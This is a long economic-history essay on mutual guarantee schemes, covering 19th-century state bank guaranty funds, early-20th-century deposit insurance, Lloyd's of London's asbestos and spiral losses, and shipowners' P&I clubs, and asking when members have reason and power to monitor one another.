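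Cotter and Rousseau (2022) found in *Correspondent Banking, Systematic Risk, and the Panic of 1893* that New York's clearinghouse banks rarely failed in 1893, but their balance sheets weakened when nonmember banks that kept deposits with them failed. Jaremski argues that the clearinghouses' exclusivity was one reason Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 and required every national bank to join.

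## State bank guaranty systems before federal deposit insurance

Legislatures in fourteen American states decided how much of one another's debt banks had to guarantee, a choice clearinghouse members made for themselves. Six states acted between 1829 and 1858 and eight more between 1907 and 1917, all before the federal government began insuring deposits in 1933. Their systems differed in the number of members, in how much one bank's failure cost the others, and in whether members could do anything about a careless bank.

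The early systems protected holders of banknotes, which made up about half the money banks supplied before 1860. Depositors could choose their bank, but a worker paid in notes had to accept whichever notes the employer offered. Golembe and Warburton (1958), in *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States During the Period 1829-1866*, conclude that lawmakers worried even more about the sudden loss of money from circulation when a bank failed than about noteholders' losses.

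### Funds and guarantees

New York (1829), Vermont (1831) and Michigan (1836) set up insurance funds. A New York member paid 0.5 per cent of its capital each year until it had paid in 3 per cent. If failures drained the fund, members had to refill it, but at no more than 0.5 per cent a year. A bank with capital of $100,000 therefore never owed more than $500 a year, whatever losses other members caused. Creditors of a failed bank usually had to wait until a receiver had sold its assets before the fund covered the shortfall.

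Indiana's system, created in 1834, had no insurance fund. Its State Bank was a group of 13 independent banks, called branches, each with its own shareholders and profits. If a failed branch's assets did not fully repay its creditors within a year, the other branches had to pay the rest, up to the value of everything they owned.

Ohio (1845) and Iowa (1858) combined the two methods but guaranteed only banknotes. The surviving branches had to redeem a failed branch's notes at once. They then recovered the money from a fund that every branch had paid into before opening. The sale of the failed branch's assets refilled the fund.

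The two kinds of system also supervised banks differently. New York had three commissioners, who together examined every bank three times a year. With about 90 member banks, each commissioner did about 90 examinations a year. The banks at first chose two of the commissioners, but from 1837 the governor appointed all three. Clement notes that the commissioners could not own bank stock, so they lost no money of their own when a bank failed. They could ask a court to stop a bank only if it was already insolvent or had broken the law. Vermont and Michigan gave their commissioners the same narrow power.

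In Indiana, each branch sent a director to the State Bank's board, which also had a president and four directors appointed by the legislature. The board examined each branch at least twice a year and could limit its dividends and lending. It could close a solvent branch that had broken no law, and the statute required it to do so when the branch's mismanagement endangered the others. The boards in Ohio and Iowa could close any branch that disobeyed an order. Branches had to contribute to the boards' expenses, so none could free-ride on inspections that the others paid for.

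| State | Members | Most that members owed for a failure | Could members' representatives close a bank? | What insured creditors received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | About 90 at first | 0.5% of capital a year | No | Full payment, some of it years late |
| Vermont | Up to 16 | 0.75% of capital a year | No | Full payment after 12 years at one bank, less than half at another |
| Michigan | 44 at the peak | 0.5% of capital a year | No | Nothing from the fund |
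| Indiana | 13 | A share of all unpaid debts | Yes | No member failed |
| Ohio | About 34 | A share of the notes | Yes | Full payment |
| Iowa | Every bank in the state | A share of the notes | Yes | No member failed |

New York's fund paid its first three claims after the panic of 1837. In 1841, four members failed with claims of more than $1.7 million, but the fund had $572,000. Three more failed the next year. The state sold nearly $1 million of bonds to cover the gap, and all the creditors had been paid by the end of 1847. By then, many noteholders who needed cash had sold their notes for 30 to 50 per cent below face value. Michigan's system had barely started when the 1837 panic began. All but one of its members closed within three years, leaving claims of about $1.1 million that the fund never paid.

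Four of Ohio's branches failed. The other branches redeemed the failed branches' notes in full, though some depositors may have lost money. Ohio's branches also rescued six others in serious trouble. Indiana and Iowa each had one branch in serious trouble, and the other branches in each state probably provided the money that kept it open.

Neither kind of system prevented panics. Indiana's branches stopped redeeming their notes for coin in May 1837, as did nearly every other bank in the country.

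### Motive, power and the size of the group

Weber (2011) argued in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865* that a system controlled moral hazard to the extent that its member banks had both a reason and the power to restrain one another. New York's banks had little reason or power to do so. Ohio's banks had the power but less reason to use it than Indiana's. Weber estimated that if a typical Indiana branch failed, each of the others would lose about 20 per cent of its capital, compared with about 5 per cent in Ohio.

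For a branch with capital of $100,000, those losses would be $20,000 in Indiana and $5,000 in Ohio. Suppose that spending $500 on monitoring would cut another branch's chance of failure by five percentage points. An Indiana branch would save $1,000 on average, so it would gain by monitoring on its own, but an Ohio branch would save only $250 and would lose money. In New York, a bank of the same size would save at most $25 for each year that the levy lasted.

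Ohio's losses per branch were smaller partly because it guaranteed only notes, but mostly because it had more branches. If each of Indiana's 12 surviving branches lost 20 per cent of its capital, together they would pay 2.4 times one branch's capital, while Ohio's 33 survivors, losing 5 per cent each, would pay 1.65 times. If only 12 branches had shared Ohio's total, each would have lost nearly 14 per cent.

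This comparison rests on two states, which also differed in other ways. Indiana's branches were the only banks in the state until 1851, and the lack of competition may have made them safer. The timing, however, favoured Ohio's system, which began during a recovery. Indiana's was only three years old when the panic of 1837 began a long depression. Golembe and Warburton found it hard to attribute Indiana's record to anything except excellent supervision.

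Economists disagree about how well these systems worked overall. Charles Calomiris argued in a 1990 article that mutual guarantees succeeded because banks that were liable for one another also regulated one another. An earlier version of Weber's *Bank liability insurance schemes before 1865* found that member banks failed somewhat more often than others, even though the systems with the most shared liability controlled risk best. But Golembe and Warburton counted fewer failures among members, both in number and as a proportion. In Indiana, 69 of the 70 banks that got into difficulty were outside the system. The results may differ because many nonmembers were "free banks", which could open without a special charter, whereas Weber also compared members with other chartered banks.

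The economist James E. Hartley rejects the claim that Indiana, Ohio and Iowa provide successful examples of banks guaranteeing one another. Goodspeed (2017), *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability*, also provides some statistical evidence against them. It compared banks in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where economic conditions were similar but the rules differed. The longer a county had been under a mutual guarantee, the more likely its banks were to fail. The timing depended on what the guarantee covered, and where it covered only notes, as in Ohio and Iowa, the extra failures came during crises. Banks in counties with longer coverage also held lower reserves, and they had larger withdrawals in the panic of 1857.

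Goodspeed's method accounts better for differences between states than Weber's. But Goodspeed also finds that guarantees of all debts were associated with more failures in ordinary years. Only Indiana had such a guarantee, and none of its branches failed, so that association probably reflects failures of other banks in the same counties. Goodspeed's results are stronger evidence against the guarantees in Ohio and Iowa than against Indiana's.

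### Funds with hundreds of members

The six early systems ended by 1866, when most banks had moved to federal charters or their state charters had expired. From 1907 to 1917, eight mostly agricultural states tried again, this time insuring deposits. According to *Deposit Insurance in Eight States During the Period 1908-1930* (Warburton, 1959), five states required all state-chartered banks to join, though Mississippi made membership voluntary for the first year. Texas banks could post bonds instead, and Kansas and Washington made membership voluntary. Nebraska's fund had 1,009 members at its peak and Texas's had 990.

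Each member bank paid a percentage of its deposits, and the rate did not depend on how carefully the bank was run. Kansas and Mississippi subtracted a bank's capital from its deposits first, which gave a small discount to safer banks. Most states also limited the extra amount they could demand from members after a failure. State officials were supposed to examine banks before admitting them, but Warburton judged most of these examinations perfunctory. The officials were probably reluctant to close banks they had allowed to operate.

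A member of a guaranty fund could not reduce its own bill much by watching any one other bank. In a fund with 1,000 equal members, a failure that cost the fund $100,000 would cost each member about $100. A member that cut another bank's chance of failure by five percentage points would therefore save itself only about $5 on average. Members could still face heavy bills if many banks failed at once. By the mid-1920s, Texas was charging its members close to the legal maximum of 2 per cent of deposits a year.

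Members could reduce their bills by leaving. If ten members owe 100 between them and five leave without paying, the others owe 20 each instead of 10, which gives them a stronger reason to leave too. Washington's fund had no failures for four years, until its largest member, which held about a fifth of the system's deposits, failed in June 1921. The maximum levy for that year did not cover the loss, and every remaining member withdrew before the next levy.

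The largest bank in the Kansas guaranty system failed in 1923. In 1926, a court ruled that banks could leave the system by giving up the securities they had pledged, without paying for past failures, and most then left. Texas changed its law in 1925 to make leaving easier, and most banks left there too, although depositors eventually received all their insured money.

Compulsory membership did not save the other funds, because the losses were too large. Farm prices had risen sharply during the First World War, and when they collapsed, many rural banks failed. Oklahoma's fund protected depositors in 82 failed banks before it ran out of money in late 1921. Another 57 members failed before the state repealed the law in 1923. South Dakota's fund paid in full for 16 failed banks and half of what it owed for the next. Depositors at another 225 failed banks received certificates, on which the fund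 eventually paid less than 3 per cent of what they were still owed. By March 1930, all eight funds had stopped operating.

### Insured banks and their neighbours

A collapse in farm prices would have ruined some banks with or without insurance, so Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, tried to separate the effect of insurance from that of the boom and bust around it. They relied on a federal ruling that kept federally chartered national banks out of the state funds. As a result, insured and uninsured banks operated in the same towns.

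Calomiris and Jaremski estimated the effect of insurance by comparing how state and national banks changed once it began. They used national banks in the same state to account for local conditions, and uninsured state banks, mostly in neighbouring states, to account for any region-wide improvement among state-chartered banks. The remaining difference was their estimate. They left out Mississippi and Washington, and their bank-level records covered 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks between 1900 and 1920.

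| Estimated change after insurance began | Deposits | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| National banks in the insured states | -13.8% | -6.5% |
| Regional change for state banks | -1.4% | +6.8% |
| Added effect of being insured | +30.8% | +24.9% |
| Total for an insured state bank | +15.6% | +25.2% |

Insured banks took deposits from their uninsured neighbours, and their lending grew even faster than their deposits. They also held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. Deposits at small insured banks grew by a further 17.3 per cent compared with those at large insured banks. The flow of deposits was strongest in counties whose crops had risen most in price during the war, where new loans were riskiest because the high prices were unlikely to last.

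Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909 that never took effect, and passed new ones later. If the conditions that led to the laws had also caused state banks to grow, the growth should have followed the first laws. But there was no large jump relative to other states until the funds began operating, in 1911 and 1916. A smaller study by Aldunate in 2015 also found that insured banks attracted more deposits, but it found no effect on risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski think its small sample may have biased this result.

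Uninsured depositors had monitored banks by taking their money elsewhere when a bank looked weak. Insurance removed their reason to do so, and the other member banks had too little at stake to take over the monitoring. A New York legislator called Hubbell had warned during the debate over the first fund in 1829 that it would relax the "public scrutiny and watchfulness which now serve to restrain or detect malconduct".

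Insurance had smaller effects in Kansas, where banks could choose whether to join, than in Nebraska and South Dakota, where membership was compulsory. Voluntary systems were not necessarily safer, however, because banks' right to leave helped to destroy the funds in Kansas and Washington.

### The private funds of 1985

After federal deposit insurance began, some states continued to charter privately run funds, mainly for savings institutions. Todd (1994), in *Lessons from the Collapse of Three State-Chartered Private Deposit Insurance Funds*, lists a series of failures that began in Mississippi in 1976 and ended in Rhode Island in 1991. The Ohio and Maryland funds collapsed in 1985.

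In Ohio, a run on one savings and loan association in Cincinnati spread to the others in the same guaranty fund. *The Ohio Banking Crisis*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, partly blames a rule that kept the fund from spreading its risks by recruiting members in other states. It also blames the Ohio law that required members to own the fund. It argues that a fund owned by its members could hardly be expected to object to their practices, whereas an independent insurer seeking a profit would have watched them closely.

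Control by members cannot be the whole explanation, since the branches had also held most of the seats on Indiana's board. Outside control did not guarantee success either. By February 1989, the federal insurer of savings and loans was effectively unable to take on any more failed institutions. Unlike Indiana's board, which could close a reckless branch before it became insolvent, the Ohio fund apparently had very little control over the institutions it insured.

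## Lloyd's of London and the asbestos losses

Lloyd's of London is an insurance market, not an insurance company. Its investors, known as Names, pledged everything they owned to back risks that most of them knew very little about. By contrast, a bank in a guaranty fund rarely lost much when another member failed. Lloyd's lost more than £9 billion for 1988 to 1992, according to The Independent, though other counts put the total nearer £8 billion. The largest loss for a single year, £2.9 billion for 1990, averaged £100,000 for each of 29,000 Names, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Huge Losses Force Lloyd's To Look for New Funding* reported.

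### Unlimited but several

Bain's *Moral Hazard and Guarantee Arrangements* describes how the market worked in the 1970s and 1980s. Names joined syndicates, each of which specialised in one kind of insurance, such as motor or marine. A managing agent ran each syndicate and employed an underwriter, who chose which risks to insure and at what price. Another firm, the members' agent, recruited Names and normally picked their syndicates. Names with jobs in the market were called "working" Names, and the rest, called "external" Names, supplied most of the capital.

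A Name's liability was unlimited but several, as HMRC's *VATINS4305*, a tax manual, confirms. If 500 Names with equal shares back a syndicate that loses £50 million, each owes £100,000, even if paying it means selling a house. If 50 of them cannot pay, the other 450 still owe only £100,000 each, and the syndicate is £5 million short.

The Central Fund supplied the missing money, which made the arrangement mutual. All Names paid into it in proportion to how much insurance Lloyd's let them write, regardless of its risk. Split equally among 30,000 Names, £5 million comes to about £167 each. A Name in a cautious motor syndicate therefore had almost no reason to check whether strangers in a storm syndicate could pay their debts.

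Names had much more reason to watch their own underwriter, but a Name who paid for an investigation would have received only one five-hundredth of the benefit.

### Old policies and new Names

In the 1950s and 1960s, Lloyd's syndicates insured American companies whose workers were breathing in asbestos dust. The resulting diseases can take twenty years or more to appear. By the 1970s the victims were suing, and the companies were claiming on their old policies. According to the England and Wales Court of Appeal in *Jaffray & Ors v Society of Lloyd's* (2002), new asbestos claims rose from about 700 a month in 1985 to 2,000 a month in 1987. Claims for industrial pollution followed.

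The way syndicates closed their accounts meant that people who joined Lloyd's decades after these policies were sold had to pay claims on them. A syndicate kept each year's account open for three years. The Names on that account then usually paid the Names on the next one a premium to take over all remaining claims, an arrangement called reinsurance to close. Because liabilities passed from account to account in this way, claims on a policy from 1955 could ruin someone who joined in 1982. Suppose the Names on one account expect £10 million of further claims and pay the next account's Names £10 million, but the claims turn out to be £40 million. The Names on the later account lose £30 million, while those on the earlier one keep the profits they have already received.

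The same underwriter acted for both sides of this bargain. That mattered less when nearly all the Names stayed on from one year to the next, since most of them were only paying themselves. But membership was growing fast, partly because Lloyd's had lowered the wealth it required of new members.

| Year | Names | Minimum wealth for a new external Name, in 1990 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 6,001 | £501,200 |
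| 1975 | 7,710 | £265,500 |
| 1979 | 17,279 | £80,100 |
| 1983 | 21,601 | £71,200 |
| 1988 | 32,433 | £113,100 |
| 1990 | 28,770 | £250,000 |

According to Bain, a working party under Lord Cromer, a former Governor of the Bank of England, recommended in 1969 that Names have a minimum wealth of £50,000, almost £350,000 in 1990 prices, and that Lloyd's keep the minimum under review as prices rose. Lloyd's instead let inflation erode it, and for some years admitted "Mini-Names" with half the usual wealth and lower underwriting limits. From 1983 it also accepted bank guarantees secured on a Name's own home, so people with no other significant asset could join.

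### The reinsurance spiral

Storms, earthquakes and industrial accidents caused another large part of the losses. Insurers commonly protect themselves against such events with excess-of-loss reinsurance, under which another insurer pays whatever part of a loss exceeds an agreed amount, up to a limit. This spreads the risk if the reinsurers are different firms, but in London in the 1980s the same syndicates often reinsured one another and then reinsured the reinsurance.

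Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the London Market* gives an example in which 200 insurers share the cover on an oil rig worth $1.2 billion. Each keeps the first $1 million of its own loss and reinsures the rest, mainly with the others. A hundred outside insurers also provide some of this reinsurance, but only in the lowest layers. If the rig suffers $300 million of damage, the 200 insurers bear $200 million and the outsiders bear $100 million.

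Once the damage exceeds $300 million, the outsiders pay nothing more. The 200 insurers pass each further claim among themselves, creating new claims on higher layers of cover, until some of them run out of reinsurance. Damage of $300 million generates $600 million of claims, but damage of $301 million generates more than $1.3 billion. The 50 insurers that bought the least reinsurance then bear every additional dollar until the damage reaches $550 million, when each has lost $6 million instead of the $1 million it meant to risk.

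Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded in July 1988. The resulting claims reportedly totalled about ten times the insured loss. Lloyd's also bore an unusually large share of the losses from other disasters. An American study of two hypothetical hurricanes in 1984 had estimated that Lloyd's would bear about 15 per cent of the losses, but it bore 36 per cent of the losses from Hurricane Hugo in 1989.

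The Central Fund made the spiral easier to build. An underwriter could insure a low layer of risk, buy equivalent cover on a higher layer from another syndicate for less, and keep the difference. This was safe only if the other syndicate would pay, and the Fund backed every syndicate at Lloyd's. Reinsurance between syndicates rose from 11.2 per cent of Lloyd's net premium income in 1982 to 32.6 per cent in 1990. Buyers of catastrophe cover normally examine an insurer's finances closely. At Lloyd's they could ignore the finances of individual syndicates, much as insured depositors had stopped worrying about their banks.

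Bain concludes that this moral hazard led Lloyd's to take on too much risk and charge too little for it. The evidence fits this, but every syndicate had the same guarantee, so there is no unguaranteed group to compare them with. The guarantee made recklessness possible, but underwriters differed in how they used it. About half of the high-risk reinsurance syndicates kept their total losses for 1988 to 1991 below 50 per cent of their premium limits, or made money.

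Bain also thinks the losses were too large to blame on ignorance, yet Bain's own paper on the spiral quotes testimony that even specialists did not fully understand this business. In *Delusions of competence* (2019), the historian Robin Pearson gives ignorance a bigger role. Pearson blames overconfidence and herding as well as greed, and notes that underwriters who insured the top layers believed those layers were virtually free of risk.

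### Who knew and who was paid

External Names depended on agents whose pay rewarded risk. According to Bain, a typical underwriter received about 1.75 per cent of the syndicate's profits, with no deduction for losses, and held about 0.2 per cent of the syndicate as a Name. If an underwriter took on business with an 80 per cent chance of earning £10 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing £60 million, the syndicate would lose £4 million on average. The underwriter would receive £195,000 in a good year and lose £120,000 in a bad one, for an average gain of £132,000. An external Name with the same 0.2 per cent stake would lose £8,000 on average.

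Some underwriters reduced even this exposure by taking small stakes and insuring themselves against losses. C. K. Murray, a deputy chairman of Lloyd's, said in 1994 that certain underwriters "have been able to make a fortune while their Names have lost".

Members' agents, who chose syndicates for the Names, could have protected them, but they too earned commission on profits. Until 1990, a loss in one syndicate did not reduce their commission on another, so they earned most by choosing syndicates that made high profits in most years and occasionally made very large losses. They also earned more by recruiting more Names, and some paid commissions to people who introduced new ones.

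An expert witness told the English courts that a Name should normally have no more than 10 per cent of their underwriting in high-risk syndicates, or 5 per cent if they were new or had limited means. In 1988, almost half of external Names had 10 per cent or more, and about 18 per cent of that year's recruits had at least 25 per cent. One Name, a dentist called Sword-Daniels, earned less than £35,000 a year, and his only substantial asset was half the equity in his house. His agent put more than 40 per cent of his underwriting into high-risk syndicates. A Name could usually underwrite premiums of up to 2.5 times their declared wealth, and the riskiest syndicates could lose as much as their whole premium limit in a bad year. A Name who underwrote the maximum, with 40 per cent of it in those syndicates, could therefore lose all their declared wealth in such a year.

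The firms that were supposed to check one another often had the same owner. Large brokers, which brought business to the syndicates, owned most of the managing agencies. At Gooda Walker, whose syndicates made some of the heaviest losses, the same group recruited Names and ran the syndicates. The Independent reported that an inquiry found the group's syndicates had regularly insured one another, and that common ownership might have kept its recruiting companies from judging the risks objectively.

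Working Names knew far more than external Names, but they could profit from this knowledge without sharing it. Pearson describes unscrupulous underwriters who passed the worst risks to "dustbin" syndicates of outsiders and the best ones to "baby" syndicates of insiders. Sir David Walker's 1992 inquiry found that professionals had received preferential treatment at the wider membership's expense, but according to The Independent, the inquiry found no fraud or conspiracy. A partner who worked beside these underwriters might have noticed such practices, but most external Names had no such contact with the market.

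Three-year accounting delayed news of losses. In the summer of 1988, around the time of the Piper Alpha explosion, Lloyd's reported an overall profit of £211 million for 1985. A Name who waited for a syndicate's result before deciding whether to stay had by then committed to several more years. The spiral added further delay, because each round of claims took at least two or three months. In October 1988, the underwriter Merrett warned Lloyd's governing committee that several disasters were falling on the same syndicates, "and yet their Names knew nothing about it".

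Merrett thought the managing agents should establish how bad the losses were, and did not favour a regulatory solution. Lloyd's central authorities generally took the same view. They approved the auditors and set minimum reserves, but left each syndicate to judge its own liabilities. They limited each syndicate's premium income but not its losses.

### The charge of recruiting to dilute

Many Names later alleged that Lloyd's leaders had known about the asbestos losses and deliberately recruited newcomers to share them, a policy the Names called "recruit to dilute". Their best evidence was a letter of February 1982, in which a group of auditors told Lloyd's that the liability for asbestosis was impossible to determine. Lloyd's wrote to agents and auditors about the problem, but syndicates kept closing their accounts and agents kept recruiting.

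The case reached trial in 2000, with Sir William Jaffray among the claimants. Mr Justice Cresswell rejected the charge, reasoning that the agents, not Lloyd's, were responsible for recruitment. On appeal, the Names' lawyers dropped the conspiracy allegation and argued that Lloyd's had lied in its brochures for applicants.

The Names won part of that argument. The England and Wales Court of Appeal held that the brochures had described a rigorous audit system involving reasonable estimates of outstanding claims, and that this description was untrue. But their claim for deceit failed because they had not proved that Lloyd's leaders knew it was untrue or were reckless about it. The judges expressed "great anxiety" that newcomers had continued to join syndicates exposed to these claims, and saw no sign that anyone at the centre of Lloyd's had considered warning them.

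The ruling did not decide whether Lloyd's had been careless, because earlier cases had established that it owed Names no duty of care. A parliamentary committee had also rejected the conspiracy theory in 1995, but found that people who joined from the mid-1980s had not received full information about the risks. Whether or not anyone intended it, recruitment spread the old losses over more people.

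### The settlement and the inspectors

Names had unlimited liability, but they could not pay more than they had. When Lloyd's announced its results for 1992, Names had £2.2 billion in unpaid and deferred debts. A committee later estimated that about 6,000 Names might be unable to pay their final bills in full without further help. Thousands more were suing their agents.

In 1996, Lloyd's offered all Names a settlement worth £3.2 billion. Those who accepted gave up their right to sue and received credits towards their debts and towards the cost of passing their old liabilities to a new company, Equitas. Only 1,752 of more than 33,000 Names had refused by the time of the trial in 2000. Equitas reinsured almost all liabilities from 1992 and earlier, so new investors would not inherit them. Names who had resigned could finally leave, provided Equitas remained able to pay. According to HMRC's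 *LLM1020*, Equitas agreed in principle in 2006 to reinsure its own liabilities with a company in Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway group.

Working out how much money Equitas needed took three years and cost more than £100 million. No individual Name could have done this, and even a syndicate would have struggled to estimate its own share of the asbestos claims. Better incentives to monitor would therefore have achieved little against the asbestos losses without a much cheaper way to estimate what the old policies would cost. In the spiral, by contrast, a central office that could see every syndicate's contracts might have noticed the same risks passing repeatedly between syndicates.

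Lloyd's began admitting companies with limited liability at the start of 1994, and they soon supplied 80 per cent of its capacity. In 2003 it stopped admitting new Names with unlimited liability and set up a franchise board, which reviews syndicates' business plans before they write the business. Outside regulation also increased after the government announced in 1998 that the Financial Services Authority would oversee the market.

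Limited liability made a central inspector more necessary. Names had to cover a reckless syndicate's losses with their own houses and savings before the Central Fund paid. A company that has lost its capital owes nothing more, so the other members have to cover its remaining losses sooner. Those members are competitors who cannot easily inspect one another's accounts, but they can all submit their plans to the same office. Lloyd's had auditors before the crisis, but they mostly checked whether a syndicate had set aside enough for risks it had already taken. A body that reviews plans in advance can stop a syndicate from taking a risk, much as Indiana's bank board could restrict a branch's lending while the branch was still solvent.

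## Mutual insurers, shipowners' clubs and insurance guaranty funds

In a mutual insurer, the policyholders own the company, so they insure one another. The Names at Lloyd's, by contrast, put up the money to insure other people's ships and factories. A stock insurer belongs to shareholders, who supply its capital and keep its profits. According to *Mutual versus stock insurers*, a stock insurer needs capital up front before it can offer insurance at a fair price, whereas a mutual can raise capital from its policyholders as it sells them cover.

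### Why policyholders might want to own their insurer

Shareholders can sometimes gain by gambling with policyholders' money. Suppose an insurer holds $100 million and owes its policyholders $90 million. Its managers could move the money into investments that will be worth either $140 million or $40 million, with equal probability. The average outcome is only $90 million, so this is a bad investment. But shareholders keep the gains if it succeeds and lose no more than their $10 million if it fails.

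| Average payoff, $ millions | No gamble | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 10 | 25 |
| Policyholders | 90 | 65 |
| Members of a mutual, who are both | 100 | 90 |

Members of a mutual would lose $10 million on average, so they have no reason to want the gamble. David Mayers and Clifford Smith stressed this advantage in a 1981 article, but they also pointed out that nobody can buy a controlling stake in a badly run mutual and replace its managers. They therefore expected mutuals to do best in kinds of insurance that leave managers little discretion. Henry Hansmann argued in 1985 that the conflict between customers and shareholders mattered most in early life insurance, because a policy could run for decades and customers could not be sure that shareholders would leave enough money to pay it.

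A mutual may also attract safer customers, because its policyholders do better when the group has few claims and worse when it has many. Bruce Smith and Michael Stutzer showed in 1990 that safer customers may accept these terms to separate themselves from riskier ones. *A theoretical note on the mutual insurance cooperatives* describes professions and industries that form mutuals because they consider themselves low risk.

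Smith and Stutzer added moral hazard to their theory in 1995. According to Müntzing's summary in *Mutuality in P&I Insurance* (2009), mutuals are most useful when the best precautions are costly and policyholders face a shared uncertainty, such as court rulings that could raise everyone's liabilities. Members who bear part of the group's losses then have a financial interest in how careful the others are.

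### Ownership without monitoring

In a mutual with thousands of members, as in the largest bank guaranty funds, each member's stake is too small to make monitoring worthwhile. But mutual ownership can reduce risk even if policyholders don't monitor each other, because it removes the shareholders who would gain from a gamble.

Lamm-Tennant and Starks (1993), in *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures*, measured the risk of stock and mutual property and liability insurers by how much their loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) varied. Stock insurers were riskier, and they also wrote relatively more business in riskier states and kinds of insurance. Mutuals may therefore have been safer because of what they chose to insure, as one would expect from Mayers and Smith's argument about managers. The comparison does not show that mutuals' policyholders took more care.

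American savings institutions provide a cleaner test of the effect of ownership, since some converted from mutual to stock ownership. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that conversions were associated with more investment in risky assets and more variable profits. Government insurance covered most deposits, so depositors had little reason to monitor under either form. However, the institutions chose whether to convert, and those already planning to take more risk may have been the most likely to convert.

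Wells, Epermanis and colleagues found a similar difference among life insurers in the 1980s. Many guaranteed pension plans a return and backed the guarantee with shares and junk bonds, and managers of stock insurers were more likely to do this than managers of mutuals. Mutuals could still fail, however. Mutual Benefit, a mutual life insurer with a conservative reputation, was one of several insurers that collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and the Cato Institute, a think tank, called its failure the "big surprise" among them.

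### Shipowners' clubs

Shipowners formed their first protection and indemnity (P&I) club in 1855, after a British law exposed them to claims that ordinary marine insurers would not cover, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026). Clubs now insure liabilities including pollution, collisions, wrecks and injuries to crew, according to *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*, a guide from the Norwegian club Gard. Members agree to contribute whatever is needed to meet one another's claims during the year. Afroze proposes similar pools for AI risks.

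A club that has charged too little can therefore demand more later through a supplementary call. In September 2024, the American Club demanded an extra 35 per cent for the year 2022/23. Gallagher's *American Club Supplementary Call* (2024) forecast that this would raise about $23 million. An owner whose premium for that year was $1 million would owe another $350,000, a year and a half after the year ended. Many clubs rarely need such calls. Skuld (2025), another Norwegian club, reported none for 2022/23 through 2025/26.

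An owner who leaves a club remains liable for calls on years whose accounts are still open, unless they pay a release call. Skuld set its release calls at 10 per cent for 2024/25 and 15 per cent for 2025/26, so an owner with a premium of $1 million in each year would pay $250,000 to be free of both. Washington's banks, by contrast, had escaped their guaranty fund by withdrawing before the next levy.

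These charges still give most owners little reason to monitor one another. The Shipowners' Club had 8,671 members, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. If they shared a $10 million claim equally, each would pay about $1,150. A member who cut the chance of that claim by five percentage points would save about $58 on average, less than the cost of visiting another member's ship.

The club sends surveyors instead. In 2024, it insured 35,733 vessels and carried out 461 surveys, about one for every 78 vessels. The Shipowners' Club's *Condition Survey Programme* reports that in 2025 about a fifth of the ships inspected had oil, waste or sediment in their machinery-space bilges.

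Clubs can find more problems with a limited number of surveys by choosing the ships most likely to have them. West P&I's *Condition surveys* requires a survey of any ship that is at least ten years old when it joins. Members must report accidents and detentions by port inspectors, either of which can prompt another survey. The club's managers appoint the surveyor and can demand repairs and then a second survey.

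Shipowners' clubs delegate to managers much of the monitoring that neighbours do themselves in a village. Bennett (2000), in *Mutuality at a Distance?*, found that the clubs relied on central managers to set entry standards and premiums, because relations among shipowners around the world were unlike those in a local community. Trust and informal knowledge still mattered. In *Mutual risk* (2001), Bennett judged the clubs' contribution to safety and environmental regulation "modest".

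Supervision is difficult partly because the managers work for the owners they supervise. Müntzing argues that they therefore rely more on premiums and advice than on binding rules, though owners may accept advice more readily from a club run for their benefit than from a profit-seeking insurer. An owner can also side with a claimant against the club. If an important customer makes a doubtful claim for damaged loading equipment, the owner may want the club to pay in full to keep the customer happy. In the worst case, the two make a side contract to invent a claim and split the proceeds at the other members' expense.

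Marine insurers in general have sometimes tolerated bad conduct they could have discouraged. Bunwaree's *Curbing "Dark" Activity at Sea* calls them "enablers" of fishing vessels that illegally switch off their tracking systems, because these vessels cannot operate without insurance.

### Twelve clubs and one pool

The International Group's twelve clubs share their largest claims and, according to the American Club, cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The limits below come from Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025), and the American Club describes how the clubs divide the pool.

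| Part of a single claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $50 million | All clubs, by tonnage, premiums and claims record |
| $50 million to $100 million | Own club pays 7.5%, and all clubs share the rest by tonnage |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers of the clubs' "overspill" risk |
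| Above $3.35 billion | Shipowners in all the clubs, through overspill calls |

Overspill calls have a limit for each ship, so the system could pay at most about $8 billion for one claim. Cover for oil pollution stops at $1 billion.

Suppose a ship causes $90 million of damage and its club has a tenth of the pool by every measure. The club pays the first $10 million and $4 million of the next $40 million. Of the last $40 million, it pays $3 million on its own and $3.7 million as its share of the rest. It pays $20.7 million in total, and the other eleven clubs pay an average of $6.3 million each. If one of them could cut the chance of this claim by five percentage points, it would save about $315,000, compared with $58 for a member of the Shipowners' Club. Grouping thousands of owners into twelve clubs thus gives each club enough at stake to care about the others' conduct.

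Clubs share information about shipowners, though they do not routinely inspect one another's ships. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* starts from the principle that if one member pays too little, the others must make up the difference. Before a club quotes for a ship that another club insures, it must ask that club for the owner's record, including anything that might affect the risk. If the owner refuses to allow this, the new club is not allowed to insure the ship. An owner therefore cannot hide a history of accidents by changing clubs.

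The clubs can also punish one another. A club that insures a ship without obtaining the record, or charges less than the agreement allows, can lose most of its right to share that ship's claims for two years. It gets nothing from the pool's ordinary layers, and its reinsurance starts at $150 million. The $90 million claim would cost it the full amount instead of $20.7 million. Three-person committees, usually including one member from outside the clubs, settle disputes. The other clubs save money by imposing this penalty, as a clearinghouse did when it excluded a weak bank.

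The penalty discourages underpricing more directly than it discourages unsafe shipping. A club that insures dangerous ships too cheaply passes some of the cost to the other clubs, but the rules also limit ordinary price competition. Müntzing describes the agreement as essentially a pricing agreement. The European Commission twice exempted it from competition law and closed a later investigation in 2012.

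### Law firms that insure one another

In 1979, several large American law firms founded the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS), a mutual, to cover malpractice claims. Its members are large enough to have a stake in one another's conduct. If 200 equal firms shared a $50 million claim, each would pay $250,000, and cutting the chance of the claim by five percentage points would save each firm $12,500 on average.

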